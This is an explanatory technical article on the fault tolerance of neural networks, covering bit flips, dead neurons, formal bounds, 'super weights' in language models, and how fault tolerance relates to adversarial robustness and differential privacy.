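# Fault tolerance of neural networks and its links to adversarial robustness and privacy

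## What does it mean for a neural network to tolerate faults?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which goes on to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the correct answers, called labels, for a large collection of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

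Fault tolerance is how well a network keeps working when some of these numbers are wrong. Engineers have cared about it for decades because networks run on chips, which can break. A newer and much smaller literature covers how fault tolerance relates to a network's resistance to two kinds of attack: causing errors with small, deliberate changes to an input, and working out whose data was used to train the network. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers.

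### Faults, errors and failures

A weight is stored in memory as a row of bits, and a stray particle or a worn-out cell can flip one of them. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An activation can be wrong because the circuit that computes it is faulty. A dead neuron, for example, outputs zero whatever its input. In training data, the typical fault is a wrong label, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Training then pulls the weights towards the wrong answer, so the fault affects many weights in the finished network, even though the memory stores each of them correctly.

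*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of work on hardware faults, lists radiation, ageing and overly aggressive voltage scaling among their causes. It divides the faults into permanent ones, such as a bit stuck at one value, and transient ones, such as a single bit flip that lasts until the next write to memory.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fault can cause an error, which can in turn cause a failure. Suppose a particle damages a memory cell in a car's camera system, and the weight stored there now reads −0.5 instead of 0.5. The damage is a *fault*, and the wrong weight is an *error*, an incorrect part of the system's internal state. If the car then overlooks a pedestrian, the system has stopped delivering the service it should, which is a *failure*. Many errors never cause a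 failure. In these terms, fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present.

Papers on neural networks use the word "fault" more loosely. They mostly apply it to the wrong value itself, since a researcher who works with the network's software never sees the broken cell behind it. They still need a *fault model*, which is a stated assumption about which values go wrong, how, how often, and whether by chance or by someone's intent.

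*Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019), for instance, assumes stuck-at-zero faults, in which a random share of the weights or neuron outputs is permanently zero. The paper attributes these faults to hardware. Chips built for neural networks keep weights in small memories beside each arithmetic unit, and a unit that cannot reach its memory reads a zero. Each unit also serves many neurons in several layers, so a single breakdown can disable many neurons at once. The paper simulates these faults by multiplying the weights or activations by a mask of ones and zeros.

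The same network can tolerate faults under one fault model and not under another. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) distinguish a crashed neuron, which sends zero, from a "Byzantine" one, which can send any value. They prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if the size of the values is unlimited, because a neuron in the last layer can send a value large enough to outweigh all the others. Tolerance is possible if there is a limit on the values a connection can carry.

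How the faults are chosen matters just as much. Ten dead neurons out of a thousand can be any of about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. If the group is random, a researcher can sample a few hundred groups and report how the network usually performs, but if an attacker picks it, only the worst group matters. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui study the worst case, in which the neurons with the largest weights die just when the input makes them most active. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, instead bound the error when a small random set of neurons or weights crashes. In learning theory, *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) gives separate results for random and adversarial faults. Surprisingly, it shows that the number of training examples a learner needs can stay manageable (technically, polynomial) even when an adversary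 may delete any set of connections, although the number of such sets is exponential in the size of the network.

### The formal definition

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, call a network ε-fault-tolerant if

$$\lVert H_N(X) - H_{N_{\text{fault}}}(X) \rVert \le \varepsilon_{ft}$$

for inputs $X$ from the dataset. $H_N(X)$ is the output of the intact network and $H_{N_{\text{fault}}}(X)$ the output of the same network with faults. Duddu, Rao and Balas trace the definition to a 1992 paper by Neti, Schneider and Young. They reserve "complete" fault tolerance for ε = 0, where the faults leave no mark on the output, and speak of graceful degradation when ε is larger.

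Suppose the intact network scores a picture 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", and the damaged network scores it 0.80 and 0.20. The output has moved by 0.1, measured by the largest change in any score, but the answer is still "cat". If the original scores were 0.52 and 0.48, lowering "cat" and raising "dog" by only 0.03 each would change the answer. A small ε limits how far the output moves, but whether the answer stays the same also depends on how far apart the original scores were.

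The inequality does not specify which faults it covers, so the fault model must. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui require the network to tolerate the loss of *any* set of neurons of a given size. They also require the damaged network to stay within ε of the correct function, rather than of the intact network. This is stricter, because a network that labels every image "cat", whether damaged or intact, satisfies the first definition with ε = 0.

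Neither version applies directly to faults in training data. Training on a wrong label produces a different network, so the comparison needs a second network trained on clean records. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data differ anyway. The natural comparison is therefore between the networks that the two training procedures tend to produce.

### Attacks on inputs and on privacy

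An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated bound, so that the network gets it wrong. For example, a forger might lighten and darken a few specks of ink on a cheque, too faintly for a clerk to notice, so that a machine reads a 1 as a 7. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon_{adv}$, that makes the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible. For images, the bound usually applies to each pixel value separately. At 8/255, the largest bound in the experiments of Duddu and colleagues, each value may move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

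*Adversarial training* prepares the network for such inputs by putting them into its lessons, much as a bank might train clerks on the best forgeries that its own experts can produce. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon_{adv}} \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $D$ is the training data, $F_\theta$ the network, $y$ the label of input $x$, and $\ell$ the loss. The formula reads from the inside out. For each example, find the permitted change that hurts most; then adjust the weights to reduce the average of those worst losses. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the training uses the worst change that an attack algorithm manages to find.

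Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, proposed treating adversarial examples as external faults, which arrive with the input, in contrast to internal faults such as lost neurons. This fits the older taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, in which an external fault can harm a system only through a vulnerability already inside it. But a network that tolerates one kind of fault does not necessarily tolerate the other. Galloway and colleagues attacked two versions of a small network that reads house numbers, and the version whose training penalized large weights lost accuracy more gradually, though it started from a lower accuracy (90% against 94%). They tested only input faults, so their results don't show whether that version would also have coped better with dead neurons.

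Privacy attacks target the training data. In *membership inference*, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in that data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was used learns that the neighbour has the illness. The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they have trained on than on new ones, so unusually high confidence about a record suggests that it was in the training data.

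*Differential privacy* limits such clues in advance. It is a property of a randomized procedure $M$, here the whole process of training. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}\, P[M(D')\in O] + \delta_{dp}$$

An old opinion-polling technique illustrates the idea. A pollster asks whether you have ever cheated on your taxes, and you toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, you tell the truth. If it lands tails, you toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon_{dp}$ is ln 3, about 1.1, and $\delta_{dp}$ is zero. Your "yes" is weak evidence that you cheated, but the pollster can estimate the share of cheats from thousands of answers. In neural networks, the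 randomness usually comes from noise added to the training steps. Smaller values of $\varepsilon_{dp}$ mean stronger protection. At 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, while at 10 they can differ by a factor of about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

The table sets these properties side by side, with tolerance of wrong training records added for comparison.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | What should hardly change |
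|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of weight faults | some weights | input, training data | the output |
| Tolerance of activation faults | some activations | input, stored weights, training data | the output |
| Adversarial robustness | the input, within a bound | weights, training data | the predicted class |
| Tolerance of training-data faults | some training records | training procedure, test inputs | accuracy after training |
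| Resistance to membership inference | presence of one training record | the other records, training procedure | the model's behaviour on that record |
| Differential privacy | one training record | the other records, training procedure | the probabilities of the possible trained models |

The letter ε appears in three of these definitions and means something different in each. A smaller $\varepsilon_{ft}$ or $\varepsilon_{dp}$ gives a stronger guarantee, but a smaller $\varepsilon_{adv}$ gives a weaker one because it restricts the attacker more. An engineer can test a finished network by damaging it or trying a membership attack on it, but can't establish from a single trained network that its training was differentially private, because that guarantee concerns all the networks the training procedure might have produced.

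### Where the question comes from

In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers assumed that neural networks naturally degrade gracefully. The thesis *Fault Tolerance of Sigmoidal Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks* attributes this assumption to an analogy with biological nervous systems, which spread computation over many cells working in parallel. If no single cell is essential, losing a few should do little harm.

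Closer study did not support this as a general rule. As early as 1989, *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, a study of networks that store and recall patterns, concluded that neural structures are not fault tolerant by definition, and that the degree of tolerance depends heavily on the assumed fault model and on what the network has stored. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) analyzed and simulated multilayer networks and found that even single errors had a relevant effect on the computation. Retraining the damaged network reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, Piuri was testing whether networks that had learned their patterns without error could mask faults completely. His results rule out inherent fault tolerance but are compatible with the weaker claim that performance often declines gradually.

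Neural networks can tolerate some faults because they have more neurons than they need. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with the smallest number of neurons for its task cannot lose any of them, since otherwise a smaller network would have been enough. Training can also make a large difference. Duddu, Rao and Balas trained the same architecture with and without a penalty on large weights. With half of the weights in the fully connected layers stuck at zero, the network trained with the penalty still classified 84.78% of its test images correctly, compared with 54.49% for the one trained without it.

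If one change to training can do that, changes made for other reasons might too. In the 2019 paper, which the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* published in 2020, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues asked how training against adversarial examples, or under differential privacy, affects a network's fault tolerance. They believed that nobody had evaluated this before. They concluded that adversarial training lowers fault tolerance and differential privacy raises it, although much of their evidence rests on an indirect measure, the gap between training and test accuracy.

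European law now gives developers a reason to want fault tolerance, adversarial robustness and privacy together. The fourth paragraph of Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and mentions backups and other redundancy as ways to achieve this. The fifth paragraph calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, among others. It does not name membership inference, but an attack that reveals who is in a confidential dataset counts as a confidentiality attack.

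Under a postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 at the latest, depending on the kind of system. Article 15 sets no numerical level for any of the properties and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It also contains no rule for cases where improving one property makes another worse.

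## How does a fault in a weight or an activation reach the output?

A fault makes one number in the network wrong. That number shifts the sums of the neurons that use it, and later layers shrink or enlarge the shift on its way to the output. The predicted class changes only if the shift at the output is large enough to overcome the *margin*, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. A change to the input must also pass through the layers and overcome the margin, so fault tolerance and adversarial robustness are plausibly related.

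### One flipped bit

Many chips store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, and a scale factor shared by many weights converts the integers back to weights. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1 and the scale factor is 1/127. A weight of about 0.5 becomes the integer 64, or 01000000 in binary. From right to left, the first seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the leftmost bit, which carries the sign, is worth −128. Flipping a bit adds its value to the integer or subtracts it.

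A floating-point number is stored much like scientific notation, with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. Its magnitude is the fraction times two to the power of the exponent, so flipping a bit in the exponent multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two.

| Format | Flipped bit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | lowest | 0.504 | 0.512 |
| 8-bit integer | the bit worth 16 | 0.504 | 0.630 |
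| 8-bit integer | the bit worth 64 | 0.504 | 0 |
| 8-bit integer | sign | 0.504 | −0.504 |
| 32-bit float | lowest fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit float | highest fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 32-bit float | lowest exponent bit | 0.5 | 1 |
| 32-bit float | second-highest exponent bit | 0.5 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 32-bit float | highest exponent bit | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit float | sign | 0.5 | −0.5 |

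Most exponent flips are fairly harmless. For a weight of 0.5, six of the eight possible flips shrink the weight and one doubles it. The exception is the highest exponent bit, which is zero in every weight smaller than 2. Flipping it multiplies the weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or yields infinity or an invalid number if the weight is 1 or more. In a network with a million such weights and a bit error rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one weight suffers this flip is 63%.

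With integers, the damage has a ceiling. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the expected squared error in a neuron's sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ when each bit of its $B$-bit integer weights flips independently with probability $p$:

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2$$

When flips are rare, the first term usually dominates. It comes from summing the squared place values of the bits, so each bit contributes four times as much as the one below it. With 8 bits, the sign bit accounts for 75% of the term and the top four bits for 99.6%. An engineer who can protect only half of the bits should protect the upper half.

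Bacellar and colleagues rank the formats by this kind of error. Weights restricted to −1 and +1 do best, followed by plain integers, integers with a shared scale factor, and floating-point numbers. Integers with a scale factor rank below plain integers because one flip in the scale factor can rescale a whole layer. Such a flip is rare. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an 8-bit offset take up 40 of about 800,000 bits. The ranking assumes that bits flip independently, but real faults can cluster. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, show measurements from one memory chip whose errors line up along columns.

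Stutz and colleagues also found that two 8-bit quantization schemes can differ greatly in accuracy when faults occur, even if they are equally accurate without faults. One reason is the range of values that the integers have to cover, because a flipped sign bit moves a weight by half of that range. If the whole network uses a single range, it must fit the largest weight in the network, so a flip in a layer of small weights can cause a change much larger than the weights around it.

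### How the error travels

If a weight is wrong by $\Delta$, the neuron's sum is wrong by $\Delta$ times the activation that the weight multiplies. The fault has no effect when that activation is zero, but it remains until someone rewrites the memory. An error in an activation spreads to every neuron it feeds in the next layer, multiplied by the connecting weight. If the cause is transient, the next input is unaffected.

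The sum then passes through the neuron's fixed function, today most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. If a neuron's sum should be 0.3 and a fault adds 5, the neuron outputs 5.3, an error of 5. If the fault subtracts 5 instead, the neuron outputs zero, an error of only 0.3. ReLU thus limits the error when a fault lowers the sum, but not when it raises the sum. The older sigmoid function maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, so no fault in the sum can change its output by more than 1.

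Later layers can amplify or shrink an error. In a simplified model from Bacellar and colleagues, each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a constant and adds a fixed amount from its own faulty weights. After ten layers, the squared error is 1,023 times what one layer adds if the constant is 2, and ten times if it is 1. If the constant is one half, the squared error stays below twice that amount at any depth. Real layers do not share one constant, but the model shows why the same bit error rate can be harmless in one deep network and ruinous in another.

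### A few weights do most of the damage

In an extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Its average accuracy on seven language tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a value of 6 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among six equally likely options. When the researchers kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other unusually large ones, some of them larger than it, average accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

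This "super weight" sits in an early layer and multiplies an already large activation. The product is a huge activation that stays the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. It persists because the model has skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. Zeroing the weight shrank the huge activation by 75%. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the huge activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered to only about 50%, so the activation explains less than half of the lost accuracy.

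*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a replication in which the published super weights were zeroed in five models. Perplexity rose drastically in all of them. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. OLMo-7B's accuracy on the same test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, even though its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. It could apparently still rank four given answers after losing the ability to predict ordinary text.

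Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models, with no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they did not search those models for unusual activations, which is how Yu and colleagues had found the super weights, so the models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

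Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, had a similar problem predicting which layers of a language model an attacker would target. Ranking by weight size missed the small matrices that attackers target, so they also considered how strongly the loss responds to each weight.

Larger components can be critical too. Some language models contain many blocks called "experts" and use only a few of them on any given piece of text. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a very small number of experts significantly lowers the quality of the output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

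How much this concentration matters depends on whether faults are random or deliberate. If one random weight in Llama-7B fails, the chance that it is the super weight is about one in 7 billion, but an attacker can look up the super weight's position because Yu and colleagues published it. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 deliberately chosen bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and reduced its accuracy to 10.1% on a task with ten classes. Another attack lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a broad exam from 70.0% to 37.0%.

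Damage also varies across layers. Rahaman and colleagues flipped bits in one layer at a time and found that, in every network they studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile while the large late layers were robust. One likely reason is that an error in an early layer passes through more layers, where it can grow. In ResNet-18, the most damaging 1% of the weights were in layers that hold 24.8% of the model. Protecting only those layers with an error-correcting code kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the bits flipped. However, these tests flipped bits only in the protected layers, so they didn't measure how faults in the rest of the network would affect accuracy.

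### A bound for inputs and weights together

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived a limit on how far the margin can move when someone alters the input and the weights at the same time. They illustrate the argument with a network of four layers,

$$f(x) = W^4\rho(W^3\rho(W^2\rho(W^1x)))$$

where $W^1$ to $W^4$ are the tables of weights and $\rho$ is a function such as ReLU, whose output never moves further than its input does. Each entry of the input may change by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and each weight in the second layer by up to $\varepsilon_2$. The other weights stay as they are.

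The derivation uses two measures of size. For a list of numbers $v$, $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. For a layer with weights $W$, $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of the absolute values of any one neuron's incoming weights. This is the most the layer can amplify a small change that affects all of its inputs.

**Layer 1.** Each input moves by at most $\varepsilon_x$, so each neuron's sum moves by at most $\varepsilon_x$ times the total of its absolute weights. ReLU cannot enlarge this. Each activation $z^1$ that leaves the layer is therefore off by at most

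$$\varepsilon_x\lVert W^1\rVert_\infty$$

**Layer 2.** Here the weights are wrong as well. Writing hats for altered values, the error in the layer's sums splits into two parts:

$$\hat W^2\hat z^1 - W^2z^1 = (\hat W^2-W^2)\,z^1 + \hat W^2(\hat z^1-z^1)$$

The first part is the error that the wrong weights would cause even with a clean input. Each weight is off by at most $\varepsilon_2$, so this part is at most $\varepsilon_2\lVert z^1\rVert_1$. The second part is the error from layer 1, passed on by the altered weights. If each neuron has $d_2$ incoming weights, altering them can raise the layer's norm by at most $d_2\varepsilon_2$. The total error in any sum is then at most

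$$\eta = \varepsilon_2\lVert z^1\rVert_1 + \varepsilon_x\lVert W^1\rVert_\infty\big(\lVert W^2\rVert_\infty + d_2\varepsilon_2\big)$$

**Layer 3.** These weights are intact, so the layer multiplies the error by at most $\lVert W^3\rVert_\infty$.

**Layer 4.** The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ depends on the difference between their two rows of weights, $W^4_a - W^4_b$. Errors that raise both scores equally cancel out. The change in the margin is therefore at most

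$$\lVert W^4_a-W^4_b\rVert_1\;\lVert W^3\rVert_\infty\;\eta$$

If the original margin between the predicted class and every other class is larger than this, no permitted combination of changes can alter the prediction. Tsai and colleagues extend the argument to networks with any number of layers and to faults in all layers at once.

The weight term and the input term inside $\eta$ are both multiplied by the norms of layers 3 and 4. Reducing those norms while keeping the margin the same would make the network provably more robust to changes in the weights or the input. This is the main theoretical reason to expect fault tolerance and adversarial robustness to occur together.

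The product of the layers' norms limits how much an error can grow, but this limit can be very loose in large networks. If each neuron in a layer has 500 incoming weights with an average absolute value of 0.04, the layer's norm is at least 20, and two such layers multiply the limit by at least 400. Actual errors partly cancel and may grow far less.

The input term contains the norm of layer 1, while the weight term contains the size of the activations that enter layer 2, so a training method can shrink one without shrinking the other. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, a network trained against adversarial inputs tolerated weight changes less well than one trained normally.

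### Crashed neurons

A neuron that dies removes its whole contribution, which may be far from a small change. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui give a simple limit for networks with one layer of hidden neurons (those between input and output). Suppose the intact network is never further than $\varepsilon'$ from the correct function and the application can accept an error of $\varepsilon$. If no neuron's output exceeds 1, the network can lose any

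$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

neurons, where $w_m$ is the largest weight, in absolute value, between a hidden neuron and the output.

A dead neuron removes its activation times its outgoing weight from the output, and this product is at most $w_m$, the largest weight. Losing $N_{\text{fail}}$ neurons therefore adds at most $N_{\text{fail}}w_m$ to an existing error of at most $\varepsilon'$. With a permitted error of 0.1, an existing error of 0.02 and a largest weight of 0.01, the network can lose any eight neurons. This guarantee is the same whether the network has a hundred neurons or ten thousand. Spare neurons help only if they make the network more accurate than it needs to be or less reliant on any one neuron.

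With several layers, the errors from dead neurons can grow on the way to the output. For $f_l$ dead neurons in layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui limit the total error to

$$C\,w_{\text{out}}\,\big(f_1\,g_2g_3\cdots g_L \;+\; f_2\,g_3\cdots g_L \;+\; \dots \;+\; f_L\big), \qquad g_k = K\,n_k\,w_k$$

Here $C$ is the largest output a neuron can have and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the largest weight leading to the output. Layer $k$ can multiply an error that reaches it by at most $g_k = K n_k w_k$, where $K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $n_k$ is the number of working neurons in the layer, and $w_k$ is the largest weight leading into it. An error from the first layer is multiplied by the factors of all the later layers, while an error from the last hidden layer is multiplied by none. With 100 working neurons and a largest weight of 0.05, the factor is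 1.25 for the standard sigmoid, whose steepest slope is 1/4, and 5 for a function whose steepest slope is 1. As in the bound of Tsai and colleagues, large weights in later layers make an early fault dangerous.

These limits describe the worst case. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) proposed a less pessimistic estimate for random crashes, which uses the average weight instead of the largest. Their motivating example is a satellite chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. Testing every possible set of 50 lost neurons would require about 2 × 10⁴⁰ tests, whereas the estimate requires only a few numbers about the network. The estimate also covers ReLU, using the largest activation in each layer in place of the sigmoid's maximum of 1. They advise designers to keep weights low and evenly spread.

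### The same function with different fault tolerance

Even these bounds do not settle whether robust networks are fault tolerant, as a small example shows. The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, and two classes. The first layer's weights have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it passes the inputs on unchanged. The second layer's weights have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). For the input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and the network predicts class 1.

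An attacker who lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 gets (0.5, 0.5), which is a tie. Changing each first-layer weight by 0.1 can also produce a tie. The weights become (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), both hidden neurons output 0.5, and both scores are 1.0. In the second layer, each weight must change by 0.2. Smaller changes of any one kind cannot produce a tie, but changing each input and each first-layer weight by 0.05 can.

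If we multiply every first-layer weight by 10 and divide every second-layer weight by 10, the hidden neurons output 6 and 4 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. The second layer's smaller weights cancel this increase, so the network gives the same scores as before for every input.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
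| Change in each input that produces a tie | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in each first-layer weight that produces a tie | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Change in each second-layer weight that produces a tie | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The same weight changes as a share of the layer's largest weight | 10% in both layers | 10% in both layers |

In absolute terms, the first layer is now ten times as tolerant and the second a tenth as tolerant. In relative terms, neither layer's tolerance has changed. The right measure depends on the hardware. If every weight suffers electrical noise of the same absolute size, rescaling changes how well each layer tolerates it. Rescaling makes no difference to a neuron stuck at zero, because its whole contribution is lost at any scale.

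The effect of a flipped bit after rescaling depends on whether the layers share a range for storing weights as integers. If each layer has its own range, the range scales with the weights, so the stored integers and the effect of every flip stay the same. If both layers share one range, it must cover the largest weight in the network, which rises from 2 to 10. A flipped sign bit can then change a second-layer weight by about 10 rather than 2, and the activation it multiplies is ten times larger. The same flip therefore changes the score by about 60 instead of 1.2.

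Neuron-splitting instead changes how well the network tolerates dead neurons. In the original network, we can replace the first hidden neuron with four copies, each with the same incoming weights and a quarter of the outgoing weight, 0.5 instead of 2. Together they contribute 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the function is again unchanged. If the original neuron dies, the scores are 0 and 0.8 and the network chooses the wrong class, but if one of the four copies dies, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 and the network still chooses the right one.

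Four neurons can now fail instead of one, but it takes two failures to do harm. If each neuron fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing at least two of the four copies is about 0.06%, compared with a 1% chance of losing the original. The second hidden neuron is still a single point of failure for inputs in class 2. Splitting it in the same way would lower the largest outgoing weight from 2 to 0.5, and the limit of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui would then allow four times as many crashes.

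However, the split network is less fault tolerant when all the second-layer weights are slightly wrong, each in the most harmful direction. It has more of these weights, so their errors add up to a larger total. A change of about 0.07 in each weight produces a tie, whereas the original network could withstand a change of almost 0.2.

Adversarial examples depend only on the function that the network computes, and so do membership inference attacks that use only the network's outputs. The original, rescaled and split networks compute the same function, so they are equally vulnerable to both attacks, although an attacker who can read the weights might tell them apart. The three networks differ in how well they tolerate faults, so neither adversarial robustness nor resistance to such membership attacks guarantees fault tolerance. If these properties do go together in practice, the reason must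 be the kinds of weights that training tends to produce.

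## How is fault tolerance measured, and what do the measures miss?

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how much damage they survive, so the direct way to measure fault tolerance is to damage a network and see how much accuracy it loses. This takes many trials because the drop in accuracy varies with the pattern of damage. Researchers therefore often use quantities they can calculate from an intact network instead. Much of the evidence on how adversarial training and differential privacy affect fault tolerance relies on one such substitute, the *generalization gap* (training accuracy minus test accuracy).

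### Injecting faults

To measure fault tolerance, an experimenter starts with a trained network and a fault model, such as one in which each stored bit flips independently with probability $p$. For this model, Stutz and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every bit, flip the bits whose number is at most $p$, and measure the network's error on test images. They repeat this with new random numbers and average the errors. Doing the same for several values of $p$ gives a curve of error against fault rate.

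Within one trial, the random numbers stay the same as $p$ rises, so the bits that flip at a low rate also flip at higher rates. Similarly, a cell in real memory that fails at one voltage will probably fail at lower voltages too. For faults in activations, Stutz and colleagues choose new bits to flip after each block of layers, because the chip stores each block's results only briefly.

The whole curve matters because the ranking of two networks can change along it. Stutz and colleagues compared several ways of storing 8-bit weights in a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images the network misclassified.

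| How the weights are stored | No faults | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63 | 86.01 | 90.71 |
| One range per layer, centred on zero | 4.36 | 5.51 | 24.76 |
| One range per layer, fitted to its weights, unsigned integers | 4.42 | 6.97 | 17.00 |
| The same, with rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32 | 5.10 | 11.28 |

The range centred on zero performs better than the fitted range without rounding at the lower fault rate but worse at the higher one, so an engineer who tested only one rate could pick the wrong scheme.

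The results also depend on which part of the network breaks. In experiments by Duddu, Rao and Balas, a network trained with a penalty on large weights was still 93.46% accurate with 60% of its neurons dead, but only 79.90% accurate after losing half of its convolutional filters (small sets of weights that the network applies across the whole image).

A network trained with faults should be tested on different ones. Stutz and colleagues found that networks trained on the error pattern of a particular memory did not tolerate patterns from other memories or voltages. Testing such a network on its training pattern would overstate its fault tolerance.

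Averaging over inputs can also hide damage. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci studied a type of network used to control robot arms. It answers each input by adding up a small set of stored weights, so one faulty weight affects only the inputs that use it. They warn that a small average error can hide a severe error over a small range of inputs, which could be devastating in real-time control. Similarly, if a fault stops a ten-class classifier from ever answering "cat", it gets every cat wrong, but its overall accuracy falls by at most ten points on a test with equal numbers of each class. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal the failure.

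### How many trials are enough?

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits and then set a growing share of its weights to zero. The version trained against adversarial examples was 98.35% accurate without faults. With 40% of its weights set to zero, its accuracy averaged 70.41% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.10 points.

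The standard error of that average is $31.10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 14 points. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to above 100%, so the experiment gives little information about the true average. The average may also be far from a typical run, since four runs at 84% and one at 15%, for example, would produce about the same mean and standard deviation.

Having so few runs also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. Dangarikar and Merkel also tested a pruned version, from which they had removed the smallest 40% of the weights before retraining. With 40% of its remaining weights at zero, this network averaged 93.60%. That is 23 points higher than the unpruned network, but the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so five runs cannot establish that pruning helped. Dangarikar and Merkel advise reading their results as general trends.

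Estimating the unpruned network's average to within a standard error of one point would have taken about 970 runs. Two would have been enough for the pruned network, whose standard deviation was 1.36 points. The standard deviation tends to be largest at intermediate fault rates. In the unpruned network, it was 0.16 points without faults, when every run worked, and 0.39 points with 80% of the weights at zero, when every run was close to chance.

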